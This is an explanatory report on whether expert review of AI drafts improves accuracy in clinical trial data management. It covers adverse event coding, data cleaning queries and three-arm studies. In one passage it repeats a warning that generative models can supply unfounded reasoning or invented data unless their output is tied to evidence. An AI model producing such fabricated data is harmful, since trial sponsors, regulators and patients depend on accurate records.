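# Expert review of AI output in clinical data management: whether it raises accuracy, and how much is needed

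## Clinical data work, where AI enters it, and how accurate people are without it

Clinical data management is the work of turning what doctors, nurses, laboratories and patients record during a clinical trial into datasets that statisticians can analyse and regulators can inspect. Data managers, medical coders, medical reviewers and statistical programmers do this work. The trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, either employs them or hires a contract research organisation to supply them. Much of their work is checking. They compare values with one another, ask hospitals about the ones that look wrong, assign standard names to free text, and write programs that convert the data between formats.

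AI systems now draft some of this work. Many recent ones use large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or code in response to instructions. A subject-matter expert (or "expert"), someone qualified to judge the draft, then accepts, changes or rejects it. How much this review adds depends partly on how accurate the same experts were before AI was used, and the best measurements of that are surprisingly old.

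### Following one adverse event

Suppose a woman in a trial of a new blood-pressure drug tells the study nurse that she has been "dizzy on getting up" since her second week on the tablets. Trial staff call this an adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. The nurse fills in an adverse event form in the electronic data capture (EDC) system, the database that the participating hospitals (the trial's sites) use to enter their data. She records the woman's words, the date the dizziness began, how severe it is and whether the investigator suspects the drug.

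The nurse means to enter 18 March as the date the dizziness began but picks 18 February. The patient took her first tablet on 10 March, so the database now shows her becoming dizzy almost three weeks before treatment. This is a discrepancy, meaning a value that is wrong, missing or inconsistent with other values. An automated check may catch it while the form is still open. If not, someone at the sponsor may find it later. *Making a distinction between data cleaning and central monitoring in clinical trials* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2021) describes how trial managers and statisticians continue cleaning the data centrally, comparing values with plausible ranges and looking for events in an impossible order. The data manager then sends the site a query, which is a request to confirm or correct the value. According to Prokscha's *Cleaning Data*, the software keeps every query permanently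 and tracks its status until someone resolves it, though companies differ in how they run the exchange. In this case, the nurse checks the patient's notes and corrects the month.

AI is used here both to detect odd values and to write about them. Abbidi and Gali (2026), in *Implementation of AI for Future Clinical Data Review*, list among the uses of generative AI drafting standard query text, summarizing why a value looks anomalous, and writing structured review notes. They also repeat a warning that such models can supply unfounded reasoning or invented data unless someone ties the output to evidence. The expert, usually a data manager or medical reviewer, sees a flagged value with a draft question beside it and must decide whether the discrepancy is real and whether the question is worth a nurse's time. The expert may never see values that the system did not flag.

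Once the date is settled, the woman's words still need a standard term, so that "dizzy on getting up", "lightheaded when standing" and "giddy in the mornings" can be counted as the same thing. Assigning that term from a dictionary is called medical coding. For adverse events the dictionary is usually MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges tens of thousands of terms in a hierarchy that ends in broad groups such as nervous system disorders. "Dizziness postural" fits the woman's report, while "Dizziness" loses the detail about standing up. "Orthostatic hypotension" means a fall in blood pressure on standing, which nobody measured, so choosing it would add a clinical finding to the trial. An AI coding tool proposes a term, often with a confidence score, and the medical coder accepts it or picks another. This is harder than it sounds, partly because all three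 terms look reasonable on a screen.

Next a statistical programmer converts the site's data into SDTM, the standard format for collected trial data. CDISC, a standards organisation for clinical research, maintains the format. The adverse event becomes one row in a dataset named AE, with columns for the nurse's original wording, the MedDRA term and the start date in an international date format. The programmer needs a mapping, which specifies the SDTM column for each form field and the rule for converting it, and code that carries out the mapping. A language model can draft both, and the programmer has to approve them. A wrong line in the mapping program spoils every row it processes, in every treatment group, whereas a wrong MedDRA term spoils only one row.

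From SDTM the programmer builds datasets in ADaM, the CDISC standard for data ready for analysis. For the statistician, these add the treatment the woman actually took, the day of the trial on which her dizziness began (day 9, counting the first tablet as day 1), and a flag showing that the event started after treatment did. With the February date, her dizziness would not have been flagged and would have been left out of the table of events arising on the drug. AI can draft the code for these derivations too. Companies have long checked this step by double programming, in which two programmers independently write code for the same result and compare their output.

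Finally, the event reaches a table in the trial report, where it adds one to the number of participants on the drug with "Dizziness postural". If the woman reports it again in May, the number stays the same, because the table counts people rather than reports. A statistician or medical writer approves the table and any AI-drafted sentence describing it. By then, what the woman told the nurse has been converted several times, and an error in any of those conversions can still leave the table looking correct.

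### Three uses of an expert

When a company says that experts oversee its AI, it may mean quite different arrangements. In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks AI output before anyone uses it and can accept, change or reject it. This review may cover every output or only a sample. A feedback loop uses the experts' corrections to change what the system produces later.

In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 coded adverse events are wrong, and an expert catches and repairs four in five errors. The example ignores correct terms that the expert might change into wrong ones. If the expert reads all 10,000, the number of wrong terms falls from 300 to 60. If the expert reads a random sample of 500, they will find about 12 of the roughly 15 errors in it, leaving about 288 in the full set. Reviewing a sample therefore repairs very little of the data, but it measures the error rate quite well.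 Finding 12 errors in 500 terms suggests a rate of 2.4%, somewhat below the true 3% because the expert misses some. The sponsor can use that estimate to decide whether to send the whole batch back.

Correcting the system may improve later batches, once engineers have turned the expert's corrections into better instructions, a longer list of synonyms or new training data, but it does nothing for the current batch beyond the items the expert has already fixed. A coder who replaces "Orthostatic hypotension" with "Dizziness postural" both fixes the row and leaves a record that the engineers can use. But evidence that reviewing every output lowers the error rate does not show that the system learns from the corrections, and a system that does learn may still need its output reviewed.

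### What "accurate" means when most values are right

Measuring a system's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is a set of answers treated as correct. Suppose a trial has 10,000 entered values, and careful comparison with hospital records shows that 200 are wrong. An AI system looks for the wrong ones.

| | Value is wrong | Value is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 160 | 98 | 258 |
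| AI does not flag it | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, here 160 plus 9,702 out of 10,000, or 98.6%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 160 of 258, or 62%. When recall is low, more missed cases reach the trial report, and when precision is low, the sites have to answer more unnecessary queries.

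The accuracy figure is high but means very little, because a system that flagged nothing would score 98%. It would miss all 200 errors and still be right about the other 9,800 values. When errors are rarer, flagging nothing can even score higher than checking. Suppose only 30 of the 10,000 values are wrong, and the system still finds 80% of the wrong values and wrongly flags 1% of the right ones. It finds 24 errors and raises about 100 false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.9%, while a system that flags nothing scores 99.7%.

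Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, prefer sensitivity and specificity to overall accuracy because neither depends on how common errors are. Specificity is the share of correct values that the system leaves alone, and it is 99% in both examples. Precision does depend on how common errors are. It drops from 62% in the first example to about 19% in the second, although the system is the same, so a precision figure from a trial with many errors is a poor guide to a trial with few.

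Accuracy is a fairer measure for medical coding, because every event needs a term and there is no rare class of "positives" to find. But it still gives more weight to common events. A tool that always codes headache and nausea correctly can score highly while doing badly on the unusual events that a safety reviewer most wants to see.

Errors in the reference standard affect all of these measures. Garza and colleagues found that researchers had compared trial data with the medical record, an earlier recording of the same data, another dataset on the same people, or a repeat interview or test. Without a trustworthy standard, they point out, one can count differences but cannot tell which source is wrong, and agreement between two sources may differ a good deal from accuracy; two coders who habitually make the same mistake, for example, will agree on it.

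A reference standard for AI output has a further weakness if the people who made it saw the AI's answers. For example, an AI system might code 1,000 events and get 100 wrong. If coders work without seeing its terms and find all 100 errors, its measured accuracy is 90%. If the same coders are instead shown each AI term and asked whether it is right, and they accept 30 of the wrong ones, those terms count as correct and measured accuracy rises to 93%. A human coder who chose the right term for those 30 events is then marked wrong on all 30. A common shortcut, having experts settle only the items where the AI and a human coder disagree, has a related flaw, since the same mistake made by both is recorded as correct. The safe course is for experts to settle their answers independently before they see the output, and a study that does not report whether they did so deserves some suspicion.

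### How often people are wrong

The largest synthesis of manual error rates is the review by Garza and colleagues. They searched PubMed for quantitative reports of data quality in clinical studies and registries, followed up references, read 124 papers in full and kept 93, all from 1978 to 2008. They calculated each paper's error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of values inspected, the definition used by the Society for Clinical Data Management (SCDM), a professional body. After dropping outliers, they pooled the results of 84 papers. They published the final version, with the same figures, in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in March 2025.

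| Method | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Range across studies, errors per 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record abstraction | 6.57% (5.51 to 7.72) | 70 to 2,784 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% (0.21 to 1.60) | 2 to 358 |
| Single data entry | 0.29% (0.24 to 0.35) | 4 to 650 |
| Double data entry | 0.14% (0.08 to 0.20) | 4 to 33 |

In medical record abstraction, a person reads a patient's record and picks out the values the study needs. In single entry, one person types values from a structured form into the database. In double entry, two people do this independently and a third resolves the differences. The pooled error rate for abstraction is more than twenty times that for single entry, which suggests that people make errors far more often when deciding what a record says than when typing it. The tasks that AI now drafts, such as choosing a MedDRA term or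 judging whether two values conflict, look more like abstraction than typing, but this is an analogy, and the review contains no error rate for coding or mapping.

Only 8 of the papers had a comparison group, and most mentioned an error rate only in passing while reporting a trial. Rules for counting errors differ enough to change a rate by a factor of two or more. Garza and colleagues think that the biases mostly push reported rates down, because teams with high error rates have less reason to publish them. They stopped at 2008 because later papers, from the period when sites enter data directly into EDC systems, seldom describe their processes well enough to classify. They expect that on-screen checks have lowered the error rate of abstraction since then. The review also relied on abstraction, and when its main reader reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later, the reliability of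 the error rates was 86%.

Two smaller reports show how much accuracy depends on local conditions. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports the errors found by double entry at four study sites, each with over a million values. Error rates ranged from 0.015% to 2.12%, a roughly 140-fold difference, although the sites used a common system. After correction the recorded rate was zero at every site, but double entry can reveal an error only when the two typists' entries differ. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compared automatic extraction of lung-function results with manual chart review by double entry. The manual review left 6 errors in 1,100 values, about 0.5%, including two wrong record numbers, two wrong test dates and one male patient recorded as female. The automatic extraction was fully reproducible on the same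 100 cases, but these held numbers in structured text, which is easy for software to extract.

None of these figures measures how well a person spots errors made by someone or something else, which is the skill that review of AI output depends on. Garza and colleagues touch on it once, when they discuss whether staff should check scanned forms by eye. They cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other disciplines, and conclude that checking by eye is probably less effective than programmed checks. There is little direct evidence for trial data, though *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning* (2025) reports an error rate of 54.67% for ten experienced medical reviewers who cleaned data without AI. That figure is a percentage of wrong cleaning decisions, so it is not comparable with a percentage of mistyped fields.

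Garza and colleagues quote the Institute of Medicine's definition of good data as data that "support the same conclusions as error free data". By that test, an isolated typing error in a minor field hardly matters, but error rates of 9% or more, as in the worst quarter of abstraction studies, do. They estimate that rates in the published range could force a trial to recruit at least 20% more participants to keep its statistical power. Errors that fall evenly across the treatment groups mostly add noise, which reduces power, but even a few errors that favour one group bias the result.

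### What queries achieve

Queries are the main tool of manual cleaning, and they cost money. *Querying the Queries* (Bradford and Aird, 2021) describes a trial with 21,103 queries. Staff raised 7,560 of them (36%) by hand, at an average cost of about €150 each from start to close, or roughly €1.1 million in total. Bradford and Aird chose this trial because it had more queries than expected, so Abbidi and Gali, citing the article five years later, are wrong to give almost the same number as the figure for an average trial.

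Review changes few of the values entered, and fewer than half of those that are queried. *The adoption of risk-based CDM approaches* (Célingant, Cesario and Nadolny, 2022), a briefing paper for the SCDM, reports that TransCelerate, a consortium of drug companies, found that 3.7% of entered values changed after entry. Source data verification, in which a monitor compares the database with the hospital's own records, accounted for 1.1 percentage points, and other kinds of review for 2.6. The briefing paper also summarises a study by Stokman and colleagues (2021) of the value of cleaning data by query. In that study, 3.9% of entered values drew a query and 1.7% of all values changed as a result, which works out to about 44% of queried values. Bioforum (2020), a data-management company, describes an analysis of 20 phase III trials by a group of companies, which is probably the same study.

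Other trials gave similar results, though the numbers vary. Pronker, Geerts and colleagues analysed sponsor queries and double entry in three phase I trials at one contract research organisation and judged both inefficient, in time and cost, at detecting discrepancies. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that 71.9% of the queries in that analysis led to no change. Clinical Leader's *Risk Based Approach In Data Management* describes an analysis by Mitchel and colleagues of a trial in which staff entered data during the clinic visit. Monitors queried 3.9% of forms, and 1.4% of forms changed. Stokman's figure is also 3.9%, but the match is a coincidence because Stokman's counts single values rather than forms.

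The share of queries that lead to a change, between 28% and 44% on these figures, is a rough measure of the precision of the old system of rules and people. It is rough because a query that changes nothing can still be useful if it confirms that a strange laboratory value is real, and because sites sometimes change a value that was right. These studies can't measure recall, the share of all errors that the system caught, because nobody sent queries about errors that nobody noticed. A low yield may therefore mean that the data were clean or that the queries went to the wrong places. A vendor who shows that an AI system sends fewer fruitless queries has shown that it improves on a weak baseline for precision, but hasn't shown how many errors it misses.

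### How far AI has come by 2026

It is easier to list the uses of AI in this work than to find out who uses it. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) is the most systematic recent assessment of the evidence for each use. The authors searched the literature in July 2026 and scored each use from 0 to 8, with up to two points each for the type of study, the realism of the data, testing inside a real workflow, and reporting on oversight. No use scored above 6 or reached the highest band. Matching patients to trials did comparatively well, though most of the evidence came from past records or simulated screening. Data cleaning scored lower, and it equalled safety surveillance only when the authors doubled the weight of workflow testing. They devised the scale themselves and have not validated it. They deliberately left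 out model accuracy because whether a given accuracy is sufficient is the question at issue. The scores show how well researchers have tested these tools, and a company may widely use a tool that nobody has tested well.

Working habits in clinical data management are changing slowly. For more than a decade, regulators have urged sponsors to concentrate checks on the data that matter most to participants' safety and the trial's conclusions. *Risk-based Clinical Data Management* (Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues, 2025), a draft chapter of the SCDM's practice guide, reports that 88% of studies had adopted at least one component of this risk-based quality management by 2021, up from 53% in 2019. Veeva's *Survival of the Fastest* (2026) describes most data management departments as still checking everything. Veeva sells software for the risk-based approach and gains from making the old way look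 bad, but the two accounts are compatible. A study needs only one component to count towards the 88%, and the industry began with site monitoring, where the approach is longer established. Nadolny and colleagues say their advice rests on consensus among early adopters because the literature is limited. If Veeva is right, AI drafts are now entering many departments where people habitually check every item, regardless of its importance.

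Abbidi, who manages clinical data at Bristol-Myers Squibb, and Gali would give AI the repetitive checks and the sorting of cases by urgency, and they see a place for it in drafting text. Qualified reviewers would still judge the anomalies and answer for the decisions, and no AI system would edit the live trial database on its own. Abbidi and Gali consider AI review unworkable where the audit trail is weak, or where nobody watches for declining performance as new sites, vendors and protocol amendments change the data. Their views are based on reading the literature rather than surveying the profession, and do not cover SDTM or ADaM. They have proposed a second part with an experiment that would measure precision, recall and the share of AI-drafted queries that reviewers accept.

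## What happens to accuracy when an expert checks each AI output

The experiment that Abbidi and Gali propose would show how well reviewers do when they have AI output, but not necessarily what their review adds. Studies of reviewed AI output often merge the question of whether AI helps the expert with the question of whether the expert improves on the AI. Researchers can answer the first by comparing experts who have AI with experts who don't, but the second requires comparing the same output before and after review.

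Coders who check AI output can be more accurate than coders working alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose coders working alone assign the right MedDRA term to 880 of 1,000 adverse events, an AI system working alone gets 950 right, and coders who check the system's terms finish with 930. The vendor can truthfully report that AI raised the coders' accuracy by five percentage points, but the coders' review also took time and lowered the AI's accuracy by two points. A study that didn't measure the accuracy of the AI alone would not reveal that loss.

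A study needs three arms to answer both questions: the expert alone, the AI alone, and the expert with the AI. Researchers have to give all three the same items and score them by the same rule against the same reference standard. The AI-only arm adds little work, since the researchers need only keep a copy of the output before the expert reviews it. Most still leave it out. That is sometimes reasonable, because if the law or company policy requires a person to make the decision, the practical choice is between a person with AI and a person without it. But anyone deciding how much review to pay for needs the comparison with the AI alone.

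### The Octozi data-cleaning experiment

The earlier figure of 54.67% wrong decisions for medical reviewers without AI comes from *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, which compared the same reviewers with and without AI. Ten reviewers with at least two years' experience cleaned adverse event data for 30 minutes in a spreadsheet, then for 30 minutes on Octozi, a commercial platform that combines language models derived from Meta's Llama 4 with rules that expert reviewers helped develop.

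The researchers made the test data by recombining adverse events, drugs and medical histories from a phase III cancer trial with more than 150 patients into synthetic patients. Experts edited these until they made medical sense. The researchers then planted six kinds of discrepancies in 10% of the data points, such as a drug that didn't suit the adverse event it was supposed to treat, or a severity grade that didn't fit the description of the event. Octozi flagged suspect entries, explained why, and suggested wording for a query. The reviewer could change or reject what it proposed.

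Reviewers made the right decision on 34 of 75 entries (45.3%) with a spreadsheet and on 205 of 224 (91.5%) with Octozi. These counts are calculated from the published percentages and the entry totals.

| | Spreadsheet | With Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepant entries flagged (true positives) | 29 | 96 |
| Clean entries flagged (false positives) | 36 | 7 |
| Discrepant entries passed (false negatives) | 5 | 12 |
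| Clean entries passed (true negatives) | 5 | 109 |
| Total entries reviewed | 75 | 224 |
| Accuracy | 45.3% | 91.5% |
| Recall | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| Precision | 44.6% | 93.2% |
| Specificity | 12.2% | 94.0% |

The reviewers got through three times as many entries with Octozi and made six times as many correct decisions. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Recall rose by less than four points, and finding two more errors by spreadsheet would have more than closed the gap. The paper's headline 15-fold reduction in false alarms is measured as a share of all the entries reviewed. Among the flagged entries, which would lead to queries, the share of false alarms fell about eightfold, from 55% to 7%.

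The spreadsheet column is odd because reviewers flagged 85% of the discrepant entries and 88% of the clean ones, so flagging entries at random would have worked about as well. Experienced reviewers do not normally work like this. The paper's cost model, which takes most of its query rates from Stokman's study, assumes that medical reviewers query about 0.12% of a trial's data points and that about half of those queries lead to a change. Flagging nearly nine in ten clean entries would produce far more queries than that. People working in a spreadsheet may write down the problems and scroll past the clean rows, so that few clean rows were ever counted. If so, 45.3% is not the accuracy of manual review in the ordinary sense, and the 46-point gain is too large.

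The experiment had no AI-only arm, but the paper reports the detection system's own performance on the annotated synthetic dataset, with recall of 97.5% and precision of 77.2%. Reviewers using Octozi had lower recall (88.9%) and higher precision (93.2%). If the system had performed at the same rates on the 108 discrepant entries that the reviewers saw, it alone would have found about 105 of them and raised about 31 false alarms. The reviewers found 96 and raised 7 false alarms. By this estimate, the experts removed about 24 false alarms but also rejected about 9 real discrepancies that the AI had found. Total errors would fall from about 34 to 19, while missed discrepancies would rise from about 3 to 12. A false alarm takes some of a nurse's time, but a missed discrepancy can end up in the trial report, so it isn't obvious that the drop in total errors justifies the extra misses.

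The calculation is only an illustration, because the system and the reviewers were measured differently. The system's rates come from the annotated dataset, and the reviewers' rates come from the entries they reached in half an hour. The scoring also differed, at least for accuracy, where the system's answer counted as correct only if it named the right category of discrepancy. If the researchers had scored Octozi's flags on the 224 reviewed entries, they could have identified exactly which true findings the experts rejected.

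Other features of the design favour the AI. All three authors work for Octozi. All ten reviewers used the spreadsheet first, so they already knew the structure of the data and the kinds of error in it when they began the Octozi session. They had only a ten-minute briefing before the spreadsheet session, but a live tutorial and practice on known discrepancies before the Octozi session. Any benefit from that experience counts as a benefit of AI. Having half of the reviewers start with Octozi would have largely solved the problem of order. The data were synthetic, with six kinds of planted discrepancy that three senior specialists had named in interviews, while real trials also contain other kinds.

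### The same reviewers in a cleaner trial

Reviewers judged 75 entries by spreadsheet, of which 34 (45%) were discrepant, and 224 with Octozi, of which 108 (48%) were discrepant. These rates are much higher than the 10% of data points that contained a planted error, but the figures are compatible if each entry held several data points. With six per entry, for instance, about 47% of entries would contain at least one error. Real trial data appear to be far cleaner, since TransCelerate found that 3.7% of entered values changed after entry.

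As the earlier examples showed, precision falls when errors are rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. If *p* is the share of entries that are discrepant,

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

The next table applies the assisted reviewers' recall of 88.9% and specificity of 94.0% to 10,000 entries.

| Share of entries that are discrepant | Discrepancies flagged | Clean entries flagged | Precision |
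|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the experiment) | 4,286 | 313 | 93% |
| 10% | 889 | 543 | 62% |
| 1% | 89 | 597 | 13% |

At a 1% error rate, the same reviewers with the same tool would send almost seven needless queries for every useful one. The true figures could be better or worse. Reviewers may grow more reluctant to flag when errors are rare, which would raise specificity and lower recall. But a sponsor can't expect 93% precision in a live trial based on this experiment, and the paper's cost model relies on precision close to that level for its projected savings on needless queries.

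### Reading patient notes and published trials

Two studies in related fields used real documents. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026) looked for skin reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that remove restraints on the immune response. They drew 160 patients at random from a clinical database and asked reviewers to decide from more than two years of clinical notes whether each patient had had such a reaction. A dermatologist who specialises in these reactions read the charts and set the reference standard. The task is close to medical review in a trial, where the reviewer has to find scattered mentions of a rash and judge whether the drug is a plausible cause.

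One pair of trained reviewers, neither of them a dermatologist, read the notes unaided. Another pair also saw a provisional answer and supporting excerpts from a system built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. The unaided pair had an F1 score of 0.77 and the assisted pair 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Recall was 0.79 unaided and 0.91 assisted, and specificity was 0.87 and 0.92. The published rates imply that about 35% of the patients, or about 55, had had a reaction, and that the assisted pair identified roughly seven more of them.

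Each side had only two people, so the assisted pair may have been better readers. Agreement within the pairs also rose, from 76.5% of patients to 92.6%, but this is weak evidence of quality because two people who see the same suggestion tend to agree even when it is wrong. The time saving is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues put it at about half, but the reviewers estimated 15 minutes per chart without AI and 10 with it, a saving of one third.

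They also state that reviewers with the system outperformed the system alone. The system alone had a recall of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.88, both lower than the assisted pair's. But those figures come from a separate sample of 100 patients' notes, so part of the difference could be due to how hard the two samples were. The AI-only result may also overstate the system's accuracy, since an analyst had refined the prompts over ten rounds based on the models' scores. If about 35% of patients in that sample also had reactions, the system's F1 would be about 0.80, slightly above the unaided pair's and well below the assisted pair's. Expert review therefore probably improved accuracy here, though the study's design can't establish that.

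A much larger study comes from systematic reviewing, in which researchers copy design details and results from published papers. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) ran two processes side by side in six reviews already under way. In one, people did all the extraction. In the other, Anthropic's language model Claude (version 2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded) extracted the data and a person verified them. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced an answer judged 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

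| | AI extraction, human verification | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 91.0% (90.4 to 91.6) | 89.0% (88.3 to 89.6) |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors (95% confidence interval) | 2.5% (2.2 to 2.8) | 2.7% (2.4 to 3.1) |

The assisted process made about three fewer errors per study, out of about 148 elements, and saved a median of 41 minutes. Major errors were about equally common with and without AI assistance. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they are only as wide as they would be if all 9,341 elements were unrelated. Elements from the same paper are related, since a badly written methods section can cause several errors. The safest reading is therefore that verified AI extraction was about as accurate as human extraction and faster. In the published article, Gartlehner and colleagues similarly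 call the method a potentially viable and more efficient alternative. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, had used nearly the same numbers to claim that a language model can improve accuracy.

The comparison doesn't show how much the verifiers improved accuracy. Claude's raw output may have been 80% accurate and the verifiers corrected half of its errors, or it may already have been 91% accurate and they changed little. How much verification is worth paying for depends on which is true.

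A repeat with a newer model may add a little evidence. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a protocol for comparing human extraction with human-verified extraction by Claude Sonnet 4.6 across 100 paediatric trials. In a secondary analysis, the researchers plan to score the model's output from before verification wherever the two final versions disagree. An adjudicator will set the reference standard only for those disagreements, so errors that appear in both versions will not be counted.

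*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) again tested whether AI helps the person. Clinical research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols with and without AI, and their answers were significantly more accurate and complete with it.

### Studies that measured the AI alone

The expert's contribution looks less certain in studies that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to writing text. To combine such different results, the paper used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By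 convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), an effect called augmentation. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). There was therefore no synergy on average, meaning that the combination did not beat both people alone and AI alone.

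The effect varied with whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as an expert reviewing AI output does. Combining people and AI reduced performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and may have improved it when the task was to produce open-ended content (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Accepting or rejecting a flagged value is a task of the first kind, and drafting query text is closer to the second.

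These experiments mostly predate today's language models, but the result has held up so far. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an automated update by the same research group, covers 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest, more than 90%, can't show whether the person improved on the AI. Both syntheses also found very large differences between studies, so neither average predicts the result in a particular data management department.

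The Octozi result doesn't fit this pattern well. Reviewers working alone were right 45.3% of the time, and the system scored 83.6% by its stricter rule, so review should have lowered the system's accuracy. Instead, the rough comparison above suggests that reviewers cut its errors by about half. Either the 45.3% spreadsheet figure understates what the reviewers could do, as the strange counts suggest, or the AI-only and reviewed entries weren't comparable.

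Reviews limited to medicine have less evidence to draw on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Their pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy rests on two of these, and its interval is too wide to be informative, running from a twelfth of the unaided rate to more than thirty times it. In studies with three arms, clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an earlier meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies, which found that human-AI teams outperformed both the humans alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Most of this research concerns diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found fewer on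 administrative workflows, the closest topic it covers to data management.

The three-arm study nearest to clinical trial data is about prescreening, in which research staff read patient records to see who might qualify for a cancer trial. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, a randomized evaluation on real records compared staff alone, AI alone and staff with AI. Staff with AI were the most accurate and AI alone the least. Parikh, who co-led the study, reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that accuracy was 76% for staff with AI and 71% for staff alone. Mendel.ai paid for the study, although Winship states that the company had no part in the design or analysis. Staff took about 37 minutes to review a chart with or without AI. Parikh thinks that AI reduced the time they spent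 searching, but that they used the time saved to check its work.

*Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening* reports an older pilot in which a system for matching breast cancer patients to trials was 87.6% accurate by itself and 90.6% accurate once research staff had validated the patient attributes it used. This removed about a quarter of the errors. The staff corrected the inputs, such as a tumour stage on which two records conflicted, and the system then worked out eligibility. Correcting inputs is a narrower task than judging the final answer, and may be easier to do well.

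In other studies, the AI alone has often matched or beaten the assisted expert. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They all did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did better than any of them. Its developers had trained it on the same reference standard that the researchers used for scoring, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with one clinic's conventions. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* found, based on only five cases, that AI alone and physicians with AI did about equally well, and both did better than physicians alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI. However,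 the estimate was so imprecise that the physicians' odds of a correct answer could have been less than half the AI's or more than three times as high.

*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a different result for a writing task. Thirty healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care for medical validity, and they rated physician-revised AI drafts higher than either the physicians' own texts or the unrevised drafts. This agrees with the more favourable result for open-ended content in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a rating of a text is a less objective measure than a count of wrong values.

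| Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial prescreening, accuracy (Parikh; Winship Cancer Institute) | 71% | Below person alone | 76% |
| Chinese medicine cases, mean score | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| End-of-life explanations, ratings of 4 or more out of 5 | 64.6% | 53.3% | 85.4% |

None of these studies concerns medical coding, SDTM mapping or the cleaning of a trial database.

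### When an expert can improve on the AI

An expert and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if they make mistakes on different items. If the expert would get the same items wrong as the AI, checking can't correct any of them. Choosing between their answers can't raise accuracy above the share of items that at least one of them gets right. There is some evidence that their mistakes do differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of diagnosis in which people and AI systems made systematically different errors, so that groups containing several of each were the most accurate. The study used written case descriptions, and it combined separate judgements rather than having one person check one draft.

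The expert also has to know when to override the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks, which included telling fake hotel reviews from real ones and classifying photographs of birds.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

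If people and AI erred independently, which the figures don't show, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Those are the highest scores people could have reached by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Choosing at random whenever the two disagreed would have scored 64% and 77%, midway between the person's accuracy and the AI's. The actual results were higher, at 69% and 90%, but on hotel reviews people would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answer. Under the same assumption, the AI was right in about 69% of the disagreements over hotel reviews, and the person was right in about 61% of those over birds.

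Overriding the AI raises accuracy only where the expert's answers are right more often than the AI answers they replace. An expert who is more accurate than the AI overall is more likely to achieve this, but a less accurate expert can still raise accuracy by overriding only on the kinds of item where the AI is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling which of their own judgements to trust. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits both examples.

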